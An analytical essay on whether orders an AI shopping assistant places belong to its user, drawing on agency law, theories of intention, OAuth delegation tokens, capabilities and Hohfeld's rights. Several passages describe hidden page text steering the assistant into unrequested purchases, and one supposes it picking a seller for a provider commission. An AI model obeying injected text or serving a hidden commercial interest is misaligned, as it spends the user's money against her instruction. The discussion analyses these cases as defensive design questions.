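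The legal test for a representative's authority is difficult to apply to software. A representative lacks authority if the representative "did not believe, or could not reasonably have believed" that the principal had granted it. We can check what would have been reasonable by asking what a sensible person with the same information would have done, but we can check what the AI system believed only if it has beliefs.

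### Can software accept a role?

Garcia-Godinez requires a proxy to be an agent capable of intention. The proxy must also accept the role, because nobody can impose it. This rules out mere instruments. If Alessandro uses a map to show someone where he lives, he doesn't act through the map the way a client acts through a lawyer.

For Garcia-Godinez, accepting the role means taking on an obligation and the risk of having to compensate someone. An assistant can write "I'll order it now", and it declines some requests. But Ana's assistant has no money to compensate anyone with, and it is doubtful whether writing those words commits it to anything.

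Ludwig's account involves acceptance by more people. A $20 bill works as money because the people who trade with it accept it as money, and Ludwig calls this kind of function a status function. A status role is a status function that a person performs by exercising their own agency, such as being a spokesperson. A spokesperson's audience has to be able to recognize that she is speaking in that role. A shop that sees only Ana's session may not know an assistant is involved, so it may not be able to recognize the assistant as her representative.

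Desai and Riedl describe nearly the reverse situation in the law, where a seller doesn't know that the representative it deals with has a principal, and so relies on the representative to perform the contract. Ana's shop knows about Ana, the principal, but not about the assistant. This difference may matter less than it seems, since we recognize a spokesperson mainly to know whose announcement she is making, and the shop already takes the order to be Ana's.

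The assistant's lack of acceptance is harder to explain away. Ludwig denies that a court-appointed guardian is a child's proxy. The guardian may sell the child's property, but we don't say that the child sold it, because the child never authorized the guardian. Ana did authorize her assistant, but the assistant, unlike the guardian, perhaps can't accept a role.

The provider doesn't fit the role of proxy well. A company can accept a role and pay compensation, but Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, which is hardly an acceptance, and Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation. Nobody at the provider formed an intention about Ana's kettle either. And the provider would have carried out the order only through the AI system, so we would still have to ask whether the system was the provider's proxy or its tool.

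A more promising approach keeps the limits on authorization but doesn't treat the assistant as a proxy. Objects as well as people can have status functions, and one of Ludwig's examples is a royal seal. A seal can't accept a role, but people can still treat a sealed document as the monarch's if someone with the right to use the seal applied it. Similarly, Ana and the shop could treat an order as hers if the assistant followed her instruction in placing it. Her instruction would set the limits, and the assistant wouldn't need to hold a role.

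Other writers also borrow parts of the law in this way. Kolt (2026) uses the law and economics of representation to identify problems with AI systems, such as how much discretion they have and whether they are loyal. Desai and Riedl use the same law to specify harms to avoid, although they think it is a mistake to equate software with human representatives.

The comparison with a seal works for orders within Ana's instruction. A human proxy who goes beyond the instruction becomes the author of the act, but a seal can't be the author of anything. So if the switch to seller B was unauthorized, either the AI system was its author or nobody was.

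### Did the model mean to buy from seller B?

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposed a definition of intention that can apply to AI systems. Roughly, a system intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that the other action also guaranteed the outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants, but she wouldn't bother if they were certain to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow. Bob sets fire to his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He would still start the fire if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car.

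The formal version uses a causal model containing the system's decision, other variables and a utility U, a number for how good the result is for the system. Let π be the policy the system follows, π′ an alternative and Y a set of outcomes. The system intentionally causes the outcomes in Y if there is some π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π]

and no smaller set of outcomes would satisfy this. In other words, the alternative becomes at least as good once Y comes for free. Y can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Alice might give to charity to help people, to look good and to get a tax deduction. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but the requirement that Y contain nothing superfluous excludes this. (The full definition also specifies the circumstances in which the system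 intends each outcome.)

In the kettle example, let U be 1 if a kettle is on its way to Ana and 0 if not. Seller A has run out, so ordering from seller B gives 1 and stopping gives 0. Suppose an order with seller B would exist even if the assistant stopped. Stopping would then also give 1, so the condition holds, and the assistant intended the order as a means of getting the kettle. Suppose instead that seller B's sales would rise anyway because of other customers. Stopping would still give 0, so the rise in sales was only a side effect.

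By this definition, if the assistant noticed the change of seller, it intended to buy from seller B even though Ana didn't. It may have missed the change if the shop kept the same button and altered only the seller's name in small print. Ward and colleagues make intention depend on how the system itself represents the situation, so in that case the assistant would not have intended to buy from seller B, just as Hamlet did not intend to kill Polonius.

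A model's picture of the situation is hard to examine directly, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An observer makes an outcome certain and checks whether the system changes what it does. The two definitions agree for a system that always picks the best policy, however its environment changes, and that switches policies only when it gains by doing so.

Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model. A user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user said an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended aspirin. The researchers took this as evidence that it had intended to get the user to seek help. In another test, they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit and stopped once the user said the word, but kept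 hinting if the user said "apple".

In one awkward result, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user named the explosive and claimed to know already how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognized what the text was about until the user named the explosive. The extra sentence may instead have changed how it weighed being helpful against avoiding harm. In either case, the sentence was meant to hold one outcome fixed but changed something else too. These were individual demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far language models fit the assumptions behind the definition.

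The behavioural test is also easy to pass. Any system that adapts when an outcome becomes certain can count as having an intention, even a thermostat that stops heating a room something else has already warmed. Anscombe's "Why?" test is harder, because the person must be able to give a reason. An assistant can easily give a reason for choosing seller B, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats models' reports about themselves as weak evidence.

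### Degrees of agency

One response to the thermostat is to accept that agency comes in degrees. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, which at a minimum means behaving in ways that we can usefully predict or explain by ascribing goals
- autonomy, the ability to function without someone else's intervention
- efficacy, the ability to affect the world without someone else's help
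- planning over longer periods
- intentionality, the ability to act for reasons.

Dung holds that language models without tools lack efficacy because they only produce text. He also notes that ChatGPT does nothing until someone prompts it. Ana's assistant still needs her request before it starts, but it has a browser and can place an order. It can also look for another seller when the first is out of stock, which takes at least a little planning.

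Intentionality is harder to establish. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, but leaves open whether a system could act for reasons in less demanding ways. Nothing about the switch shows that the assistant reflected on its reasons like this. Dung defines agency without reference to consciousness, so on this account a lack of consciousness wouldn't settle the matter, although Zhang and Varshney thought it would.

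Luciano Floridi separates agency from the mind still more sharply, describing AI as agency without intelligence. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarizes Floridi's contrast between the standard and non-standard views of agency. The standard view requires an agent to have beliefs and desires. On the non-standard view, an agent needs to interact with its environment, and more sophisticated agents are also autonomous and adaptable. An assistant that finds a new seller by itself is an agent on the non-standard view, whether or not it is one on the standard view.

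Fourie's own typology classifies agency by type instead of degree. Agency can be moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. A corporation's legal agency is collective and non-human, and Fourie counts it as conventional. An AI system's agency would be individual and non-human, and both the moral and legal forms of that are controversial. But something can have legal agency without meeting the demanding conditions for moral agency. A legislature could therefore let AI systems create legal rights and duties without deciding whether they have intentions. That would be a decision about how to treat AI systems, and it wouldn't show that the model was already the buyer of Ana's kettle before the law changed.

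Others doubt that current AI systems are agents in any important sense. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium held that May, where the philosopher Anandi Hattiangadi argued that language models reproduce patterns in text but have no beliefs, desires or intentions, and that behaving like agents doesn't show that they have what makes agency possible. If Hattiangadi is right, Ward and colleagues' test detects only a resemblance to agency. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a theory on which a model's words are about things in the world. Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't settle whether the model uses those words intentionally, and the paper finds no strong evidence that it does.

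Xabier Barandiaran suggested at the symposium that current AI may be intelligence without agency, the reverse of Floridi's "agency without intelligence". For Barandiaran, agents actively maintain themselves and some outcomes matter to them, as with living organisms. Marion Korosec-Serfaty argued that artifacts get their purposes from outside, whereas natural beings have an internal source of purpose.

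Not all of these objections are relevant to Ana's order. A human clerk who buys a kettle for her also gets that goal from outside, and another speaker, Jeff Sebo, warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans. Barandiaran's conditions would seem to exclude corporations, which place orders every day, so they may describe living agents correctly without settling who can buy a kettle. Hattiangadi's objection is the most relevant, because Garcia-Godinez requires the proxy to execute the order intentionally. The behavioural evidence doesn't refute it, and the philosophers at the symposium didn't agree on what other evidence would.

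### Attribution while the question stays open

We don't need to answer this question for orders within Ana's instruction. If the assistant is a tool, she bought the kettle with it. If it is a proxy, she is the author of the purchase. Even if the model is an agent in its own right, she is still the buyer. In one of Ludwig's examples, a person gives a proxy power of attorney to attend the closing of a house sale. The proxy signs the documents, but the principal sells the house. Similarly, it could be true both that the model clicked the button and that Ana bought the kettle.

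The positions differ on who made the purchase if the assistant switches to seller B without Ana's authorization. On the tool view, Ana bought from seller B unintentionally. On the proxy view, she didn't buy from seller B, and the assistant is the author of the purchase if it can be one. If the assistant is an agent, it bought from seller B, whether or not it was her proxy.

But much of this disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed that the model intends nothing, because they would still have to decide whether Ana is the author of an order she neither intended nor authorized. Under the tool view, she is the author because her instrument caused the order, while under the proxy view she isn't, because the order went beyond what she had authorized.

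The proxy view seems better on this point, even if the assistant isn't literally a proxy, because it gives weight to Ana's choice of seller. If the model can't be an author either, the proxy view implies that the order has no author. That is less strange than it sounds. When a dog breaks a vase, its owner may have to pay, but we don't treat the breaking as any person's act.

Dominic Martin recommended at the symposium that debates about AI start with the normative question at stake, not with whether the systems are truly conscious. In the kettle case, that means asking what Ana's instruction covered and whether the assistant should have checked with her. Her message, the shop's stock and the price help answer both questions without a theory of machine intention.

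The model's goal can still matter. If the assistant chose seller B because the provider earns a commission there, the order and the kettle would be the same as before. Ward and colleagues discuss a similar problem with two AI systems that learned to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One had trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. The other had trained with the coin in various places, and it went for the coin. On the original levels, both would have run to the right.

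Someone could test the assistant in a similar way by giving it the same task with seller A in stock. If it still chose seller B, it hadn't switched because seller A was out of stock. If it returned to seller A when the commission was removed, the commission was probably the reason. These results would be useful evidence even if the model had no intentions, because they would show whose purpose the switch served. If the provider had built in the preference, the provider would have initiated the switch, much as the seller in the earlier case initiated the purchase of the warranty. If the preference had emerged in training without anyone intending it, nobody would have initiated the switch.

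The commission might also affect whether the purchase was within Ana's authorization, even if she had left the choice of seller open. Garcia-Godinez doesn't think proxies must always act in the principal's best interest. But if a chief executive with the authority to negotiate a contract takes kickbacks to secure the deal, the company can argue that this went beyond the authority it gave. Ana could argue the same about an assistant that picked seller B for the commission, even though the kettle cost less than $40.

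## What does the use of a person's credentials prove?

If Ana disputes the order from seller B, the shop will point to records showing that the order came through her account. She needn't deny this, because her complaint is that she asked for a different seller. The shop's computers had no information about that request when they accepted the order.

They had checked two other things. Authentication means establishing who made a request, and authorization, or access control, means deciding whether to trust that party on it. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1993) gives the example of a user who wants the computer to delete his files. He needs a way to prove that the command is his and not an intruder's, and the system has to decide whether his request is sufficient grounds for deleting them. The shop took the request to be Ana's because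 it carried her session, and accepted it because her account has permission to place orders.

Strictly speaking, the shop authenticated a session and inferred who was using it. The reliability of that inference depends on the kind of credential and on who else could have used it.

### Holding a credential

If Ana has her bicycle, usually nobody else has it. Credentials are different because they are information. If she gives the provider her password, they both have it, and the shop can't tell which of them entered it. The same is true of the cookie that keeps her logged in.

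OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a program get limited access to an account held elsewhere without being given the password. The program asks the account holder for permission, exchanges that permission for a token at an authorization server, and presents the token to the server that holds the account. A token can give less access than a password, because it may cover only some operations and expire after, say, an hour.

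Many of these credentials are bearer tokens. Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, define a bearer token as one that any holder can use in every way that any other holder can. The holder doesn't also have to prove possession of a secret cryptographic key. A cinema ticket works similarly, since it admits whoever holds it, no matter who paid for it.

Jones and Hardt list several ways to abuse a token. An attacker may forge one, change its expiry date, replay one that has already served its purpose, or get a server to accept one meant for a different server. A digital signature exposes forgery and alteration, but a stolen token still has a valid signature. For bank transfers and other high-stakes operations, South describes a stricter arrangement that ties each token to its proper sender, so a thief who has only the token can't use it. This doesn't help distinguish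 Ana from an assistant that works in her own browser with her permission.

### Who can start an order and who can stop it

Where the session is kept determines whether Ana can place or stop an order directly or only through the provider. Even if it is kept on the provider's computer, she might be able to log in to the shop from her phone and end all other sessions, if the shop offers that. The shop can end any session and refuse any order, whoever holds the credential. It could even enter an order that nobody sent, because the account is a set of records on the shop's own computers.

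A person who can start an operation can't always stop it. South points out that cancelling a bearer token can be difficult, especially when one AI system has passed part of its task to another. Some newer kinds of token let the holder make a more restricted version without contacting the issuer. If Ana then withdraws her permission from the assistant, there is no clear way to cancel those restricted versions immediately. One precaution is to limit how many operations a credential allows. With a credential good for one purchase, the assistant could still buy one kettle after Ana changed her mind, but no more.

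### Possession as a fact in law

The law has long distinguished possessing a thing from having a right to it. A thief possesses a stolen bicycle that the victim still owns. Nobody can physically hold a digital asset, such as a unit of cryptocurrency, so lawyers have needed a substitute for possession. According to Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce publishes report on control of digital assets*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, described control as the factual concept that serves this purpose. The Commission preferred to let the courts develop the concept rather than have a statute define it, since no statute defines possession either.

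A more exact test appears in UNIDROIT's *Master Copy Principles plus Comments with Questions* (2022), a draft of international principles from an intergovernmental institute for private law. Under the draft, a person controls a digital asset if the person can show:

- the exclusive ability to transfer control of it to someone else
- the exclusive ability to prevent others from getting substantially all of its benefit
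- the ability to get substantially all of that benefit.

Article 12 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law for US states, defines control through similar powers.

These are abilities, not rights, so a thief who moves Ana's cryptocurrency into a wallet that only he can open controls it. Control in this sense is the same as possession in this report, except that control must be exclusive. Neither Ana nor the provider would pass the test for a session on the provider's computer, because the provider can use the session, Ana may be able to end it from her phone, and the shop can overrule them both. UNIDROIT wrote the test for transferring assets and using them as security for loans, where it matters who alone can dispose of the asset. Ordering a kettle doesn't require exclusive control, so several parties may have been able to place the order.

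### The confused deputy

A person may be able to direct the use of a credential that someone else rightfully holds. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file for its debugging information. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, where it also recorded statistics on how people used the programming language in a file called STAT. To let the compiler write to STAT, the company gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX.

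The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file called BILL. A customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place to write the debugging information. When the compiler tried to open BILL, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had its licence. The debugging information overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious repairs. The compiler could reject files outside the customer's own directory, but customers had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could reject all files in SYSX, but someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could reject BILL by name, but BILL wasn't the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare eventually added an operation that let a program specify whether it was using its own authority or the customer's. A request to open BILL on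 the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs turned out to need more than two authorities, and authority over things other than files.

Hardy thought the problem arose because the compiler acted for two parties, with authority from each, and had no way to keep the two authorities apart. His solution was capabilities. A capability is a credential that identifies a particular object and permits its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one for STAT, and the customer would supply another for the debugging file. Knowing the name BILL would no longer help a customer who lacked access to that file, because the customer would have no capability to supply for it.

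Ana's assistant becomes a confused deputy when hidden text on a product page gets it to buy something. The seller can't use her account, but the assistant can, and it follows the seller's instructions. The comparison with the compiler isn't exact, because the compiler had authority from two parties, while the assistant gets instructions from two parties but authority only from Ana.

Capabilities would help her somewhat. If the assistant held a capability to buy one kettle for at most $40, instead of her whole session, hidden text couldn't make it add the $12 warranty, but could still determine which kettle she got. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk relate protection from such attacks to integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input doesn't influence trusted results. An assistant that chooses products by reading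 sellers' descriptions can hardly meet that standard in full.

### Should the shop obey "the assistant for Ana"?

The shop would know more if each request identified both the sender and the person it was for. Abadi and colleagues worked out a logic for such requests. Its "principals" include people and machines, and also keys and communication channels. These are the main expressions:

- A says s: the principal A makes the statement s, which can be a command such as "place the order".
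- A speaks for B, written A ⇒ B: whatever A says, B counts as saying too.
- A controls s: if A says s, then s. When s is a command, this means that the server will obey A.
- B quoting A, written B|A: B says that A says something, whether or not A has delegated anything to B.
- B for A: B quotes A, and A has delegated to B.

"Controls" covers only access permission here. The access list for a command is a list of the principals that control it.

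When Ana logs in to a shop's website, the shop treats requests from her session as requests from Ana. Ana controls orders on her account, so the shop places any order sent from the session. The doubtful premise is that the session's requests come from Ana, since the shop relies on it whoever is using the session. If hidden text led an AI system to place an order through her session, the shop would still conclude that Ana asked for it.

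Suppose instead that the assistant has its own cryptographic key and openly sends the order on her behalf. Let r be "place the order for the $38 kettle". The shop can reason as follows:

1. The assistant's key speaks for the assistant. The shop accepts this because an authority it trusts has signed a certificate to that effect.
2. The assistant's key says that Ana says r. This is the message the shop received.
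3. So the assistant says that Ana says r, or in other words, the assistant quoting Ana says r.

If "the assistant quoting Ana" were on the access list, the shop could place the order now. That would be careless, because Ana has contributed nothing to the proof. Suppose the list contains only "Ana" and "the assistant for Ana". Neither of them has said r yet, so the shop has to refuse unless it also has a delegation certificate signed with Ana's key. With the certificate, it can continue:

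4. Ana's key says that the assistant serves Ana, which means that it is her delegate.
5. Ana's key speaks for Ana, so Ana says that the assistant serves her.
6. The shop trusts Ana about who serves her, so the assistant does serve her.
7. The assistant quoting Ana says r, and the assistant serves Ana. So the assistant for Ana says r.
8. The assistant for Ana controls r, because it is on the access list. So r, and the shop places the order.

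To justify the seventh step, Abadi and colleagues imagine a delegation server, D, that backs up a delegate's quotations. "B for A" means that B and D both quote A, which they write as (B ∧ D)|A. When Ana delegates to the assistant, she agrees that whatever it quotes her as saying, D will quote her as saying too. The shop can therefore treat one quotation from the assistant as a quotation from both. D doesn't have to exist, and they remark that it may be better if it doesn't, because then nobody can attack it.

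The proof doesn't conclude that Ana says r. All eight steps still hold if hidden text has led the assistant to quote her falsely, because the shop relies only on the assistant having quoted her and on her having made it her delegate. The shop can therefore follow its own rules and still place an order she didn't initiate. Unlike with the session, it doesn't have to believe anything false about her to do this.

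Ana could reduce the risk by delegating in a role, such as "Ana as kettle buyer", and the shop's list could limit that role to buying kettles for up to $40. A program that has received only the restricted role can't recover her full powers by itself. The shop can also consider the assistant's identity, just as a file server can refuse a workstation known to be malicious even when a legitimate user has logged on to it. Whether a shop is entitled to turn away an assistant that its customer has sent is a separate question. Abadi and colleagues conclude that the meaning of delegation is a matter of policy or convention, because its effect depends on what lists like the shop's contain.

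### One name in the token, or two

Web standards now include a similar distinction. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues describe two ways for one party to use another's rights in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. In impersonation, the assistant gets a token that identifies only Ana, and within the limits of that token the shop can't tell the assistant from Ana. In delegation, the assistant keeps its own identity and the token identifies both.

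A program gets such a token by sending an authorization server an existing token that represents Ana. For delegation, it also sends a second token representing the party that will act for her. If it sends only Ana's token, the result can only be impersonation.

In the delegation token, a field called "sub" identifies the subject, Ana, and a field called "act" identifies the actor. If the shopping assistant hands the checkout to a separate payment assistant, one "act" field goes inside another:

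```
"sub": "ana",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-assistant",
  "act": { "sub": "shopping-assistant" }
}
```

The outermost actor is the one acting now, and the inner name records who acted earlier. Under the standard, the shop must ignore earlier actors when it decides whether to grant access. So it could refuse this order because it distrusts the payment assistant, but not because the shopping assistant took part.

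Another field, "may_act", identifies a party eligible to act for the subject. An authorization server can check it before issuing a token. It comes closer than "act" to recording an entitlement, but it doesn't specify what that party may do for Ana.

### Two log entries for the kettle

Consider two entries that the shop's log might contain for the same order:

```
14:02:11  order  kettle  $38  subject=ana
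14:02:11  order  kettle  $38  subject=ana  actor=shopping-assistant
```

| | Only Ana named | Ana and the assistant named |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | Open. Ana may have ordered by hand or through an assistant, or a thief may have used her session. | Open. Ana's request or hidden text may have led the assistant to order. |
| Possession | Someone had a working credential for Ana's account. | Someone had a working credential for acting as the assistant on Ana's behalf. |
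| Entitlement | Ana's account had access permission to order. Whether she authorized this order is open. | The token's issuer also accepted the assistant as Ana's delegate. Whether she authorized this order is open. |

The assistant's name mainly improves the evidence about possession. From it, an investigator can infer that Ana probably did not press the button herself and can tell whose records to ask for next. South recommends tokens with both identities so that a log can show who authorized an operation and which AI system carried it out.

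An assistant that works through Ana's session leaves only her name, so the lack of an assistant's name proves very little. According to South, assistants that operate a browser like a person bypass the controls built for programs that present tokens. One response is Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which an assistant's software signs its requests to websites. The signature would show the shop which company's software had sent the order, but it wouldn't be evidence that Ana had delegated anything to that software.

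### Signed purchases

Direct evidence of initiation would have to include a record of what Ana asked for. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is meant to record this in signed documents called mandates. As South describes it, the user's instruction goes into a signed Intent Mandate. When the assistant finds something suitable, the user approves that particular purchase by signing a Cart Mandate. If the user has authorized the task in advance, the assistant can produce the Cart Mandate itself, provided the purchase exactly meets the Intent Mandate's conditions.

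Suppose Ana's Intent Mandate is for one kettle from seller A at no more than $40. A cart from seller B, or one that comes to $50 with a warranty, doesn't match. A computer could check this before the order goes through. But if software turned Ana's message into the mandate, the mandate may misstate what she wanted, and she would have had to notice the mistake before signing.

If Ana signed the cart with the warranty in it, that is good evidence that she bought the warranty, even if a seller's hidden text put it there, because she had a chance to read what she was approving. But the signature proves only that someone used her signing key, and South warns that people who get too many approval requests start to approve them by reflex.

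South holds that this chain of evidence answers the questions of authorization and authenticity. It seems to me to do that fairly well for whatever the mandate specifies, and much less well for what it leaves open. If Ana's mandate names no seller, a $38 kettle from seller S complies with it whether the assistant compared ten kettles or obeyed hidden text on the first page. (Who has to pay for a purchase outside the mandate is a separate question.)

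### Proposals for identifying AI systems

Several proposals from 2026 address gaps in these records. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing standards have no consistent way to represent who is acting for whom across different kinds of token, or to classify actors by type. The shop might see "shopping-assistant" in a token and not know whether it was a person's job title or a piece of software.

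Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard permits nested actors but has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain they form. They propose six sets of rules, some of which disclose the whole chain and others only part. At present, a chain could omit an assistant that took part, and the shop would have no standard way to find out.

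Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, object to relying on tokens at all for this purpose. A token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, but an AI system can come up with actions that nobody listed in advance. They treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds" or "valid only on secure hardware", which the access system checks each time the AI system tries to act. Each further delegation has to be narrower than the one before. They also want these limits to be outside the model, because instructions in a prompt can't reliably prevent prompt injection. Ana's $40 limit would then hold whatever the model had read, though something it read could still steer it to a particular kettle within that limit.

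*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to establish which AI system acted, combining a fingerprint of the model, a record of how it behaves, a cryptographic identity, and a delegation that ties its actions to a responsible human. One aim is to catch someone who registers one model and then secretly runs another. This would be useful if Ana suspected that the assistant had chosen seller B for a commission, because she would need to test the model that placed the order. The delegation identifies someone to hold accountable, but it doesn't make the order that person's act.

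The best evidence of initiation is usually Ana's message and everything else the model received before it ordered, including the text of the pages it read. The provider may have kept these records, but the shop normally has only its own pages and the requests that reached it. The provider's records may also include the model's written reasoning, but this is imperfect evidence of why the model acted, since a model can be influenced by things it doesn't mention. Rerunning the task without the suspicious text, much like the test for a commission, would be more informative.

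## Who can entitle an AI system to act, the account holder or the platform?

Even a perfect record of Ana's request wouldn't show that she had the right to make it. The account might belong to her employer, or the shop might ban assistants. These are different objections, and the word "right" doesn't distinguish between them.

### Four kinds of right

In 1913 the American legal scholar Wesley Hohfeld complained that lawyers used "right" for four different relations between people. Ana's dealings with the shop include all of them:

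- A liberty, which Hohfeld called a privilege, is the absence of a duty. Ana may browse for an hour and leave without buying, because she has no duty to buy anything.
- A claim is a right in the strict sense, with a duty on the other side. Once Ana has paid for a kettle, the shop has a duty to deliver it.
- A power is an ability to change what people owe each other. If the shop lets customers cancel before dispatch, Ana can end its duty to deliver and her own duty to pay.
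- An immunity is protection from someone else's power. A seller can't put Ana in debt by posting her a kettle she never ordered.

A liberty to do something is easy to confuse with a claim, which would oblige others not to interfere. Hohfeld imagined the owners of a shrimp salad telling someone to eat it if he could, without promising not to interfere. He would wrong nobody by eating it, and an owner who held on to the dish would not wrong him. A shop could likewise allow customers to send AI assistants but block them whenever it liked.

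Having a power is also different from being at liberty to use it. If a landowner promises one neighbour not to sell to another and then does, the sale is still valid, but the landowner has broken a promise. Hohfeld distinguished both the power and the liberty from the physical ability to do what a sale requires. In Ana's case, the physical ability is a working session. She might still have that, and the power to order through an assistant, even after promising the shop that she wouldn't use one.

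### Changing what people owe by saying so

Philosophers also use the idea of a power outside the law. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz (2019), in *Normative Powers (revised)*, analysed a normative power as the ability to change a normative condition, such as what someone owes or may do. Ana uses such a power when she orders a kettle and so chooses to owe $38. She might also owe $38 if she knocked a kettle off a shelf, but not because she chose to. Chang (2020), in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, makes the same contrast with the example of someone who punches another person in the nose, and so has a reason to make amends but hasn't exercised a normative power.

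Raz held that such changes come about "normatively" and not "causally". *Normative powers* (Pruss, 2022) suggests this could mean that making a promise is part of what the obligation to keep it consists in, rather than a separate cause of that obligation. Ana's message to the assistant works in both ways. It causes a program to start, as it would if a thief had typed it, and it also authorizes an order, which the thief's message couldn't do.

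Philosophers disagree about where these powers come from. Murphy (2025), in *If You Do Have the Power to Promise*, argues against natural powers. Laitinen, in *Normative Powers, Agency, and Time*, defends powers that don't depend on any institution. In Laitinen's example, two tired strangers are in a desert. One offers to fetch water for both of them, and the other accepts and stays behind. The first stranger returns from the oasis with no water for the second. No institution's rules apply there, but Laitinen thinks the promise added a reason to bring the water.

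Ana's account wouldn't exist without the shop's rules. But *Who believes in robust normative powers?* (2026) groups authorizing with promising and consenting. If authorizing can also work without an institution's rules, Ana can make someone her representative without relying on the shop's rules, though she still needs the shop to give that representative access to the account.

### What an instruction grants

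A person who tells an assistant to do something can give a permission, a power or both. Ana's permission goes to the provider, because permission releases someone from a duty and software has no duties. Without her permission, the provider would be intruding on her account.

If Ana asks the assistant to log in and find out what she paid for her last kettle, she gives permission but no power to buy anything. Suppose instead that it orders a kettle in her name through a guest checkout, with payment on delivery. It doesn't enter her account, so it needs no permission to do that, but the order isn't hers unless she has given it the power to order. Her usual request, to buy a kettle through her account, gives both. (Even if software can't hold a power, her instruction still determines which orders count as hers.)

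Raz distinguished basic powers from chained ones. The assistant's power is chained because it depends on Ana's, and it can't extend further than hers. A proposed US law has a similar limit. The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, which Senator Mark Warner released in draft in June 2026 (Warner, 2026), would let users of large online platforms appoint AI systems to act for them, but would give those systems no greater rights of access than their users have.

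Ana can also give the AI system less authority than she has. Asking it to buy a kettle doesn't authorize it to change her delivery address. *Delegation Rights* recommends that permission to compare products shouldn't automatically cover paying for one, and that permission to summarize messages shouldn't cover sending them. It also recommends stricter requirements for actions that are irreversible or could harm other people.

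The power to order also doesn't include the power to pass the task on. Under Warner's draft, the shopping assistant could hand the checkout to another company's payment assistant only with Ana's express, specific and revocable authorization, and the payment assistant would owe her the same duties.

Ana can withdraw the power as well. *Delegation Rights* includes this in its definition, because an authorization she couldn't withdraw would be close to giving the account away. Withdrawing it should also cancel the assistant's credentials and stop any unfinished work, but these may not all happen at the same time. If Ana writes "stop" at 2:00 and the session stays open until 2:05, an order the assistant places at 2:03 has access permission but no authority. An order placed at 1:58 had both, and her message doesn't undo it. Warner's draft would require a simple way to withdraw authorization that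 also promptly informs the platform, which would shorten the gap.

### An account that belongs to an employer

Ana's employer has given her a stationery account, which plainly doesn't cover kettles. It does cover printer paper, but the company may not have allowed Ana to delegate the purchase. It may trust her with its money without trusting whatever software she picks. If the company has never mentioned assistants, it may matter how much judgment the task requires. Finding a new supplier requires much more than reordering the usual paper, which leaves the assistant very little to decide.

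Suppose the company has a rule against using AI systems. If it works like the landowner's promise, Ana still has the power to buy paper through an assistant, and the company has bought the paper, but she has broken a duty to her employer. But the rule may instead limit her power, so that an order placed by an assistant isn't the company's purchase. A policy that just says "no AI tools" doesn't settle which kind of rule it is, and the shop would receive the same order either way.

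The company can also withdraw the power from Ana, and the assistant then loses it too. If she leaves the job on Friday but her session stays open on the provider's computer, an order scheduled for Monday could go through without anyone's authority.

A law that gives rights to "users" has to deal with accounts like Ana's, where she is the user but the company is entitled to decide what happens. Warner's draft gives "each end user" the right to appoint an AI system, but "end user" is not among the thirteen terms it defines. *Delegation Rights* gives the right to the account holder, which fits better if the account holder is the company and not the employee whose name is on the login.

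### If Ana may order by hand, may software do it for her?

On her own account, Ana may order a kettle by hand. The shop's terms forbid her to have an assistant do it.

Pattison and colleagues think that an account holder should ordinarily be able to use an AI assistant. They argue that the assistant doesn't need its own entitlement because it is only a means of using the account holder's: "The entitlement remains the user's; only the mode of exercise changes." They compare the assistant to a person who makes medical decisions for a patient, because blocking that person would block the patient's own exercise of authority. They also compare it to a web browser, which visitors to a site should be able to choose for themselves.

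Ana's case is weaker than the patient's, because the patient may have no other way to decide, while Ana can still buy the kettle in a few minutes if the shop blocks her assistant. The medical comparison is much closer for a customer who can't use the website unaided, and Pattison and colleagues point out that the law has long protected screen readers.

Pattison and colleagues also consider the objection that platforms may stop people from lending their accounts to others. They answer that a human borrower might otherwise have paid for access, whereas an AI system is not a potential customer. The possible lost sale explains why a newspaper would object to a shared subscription. But the company that provides the AI system may want data or a commission from the arrangement. They address part of this worry by replying that collecting training data on the side would go beyond what the user had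 delegated.

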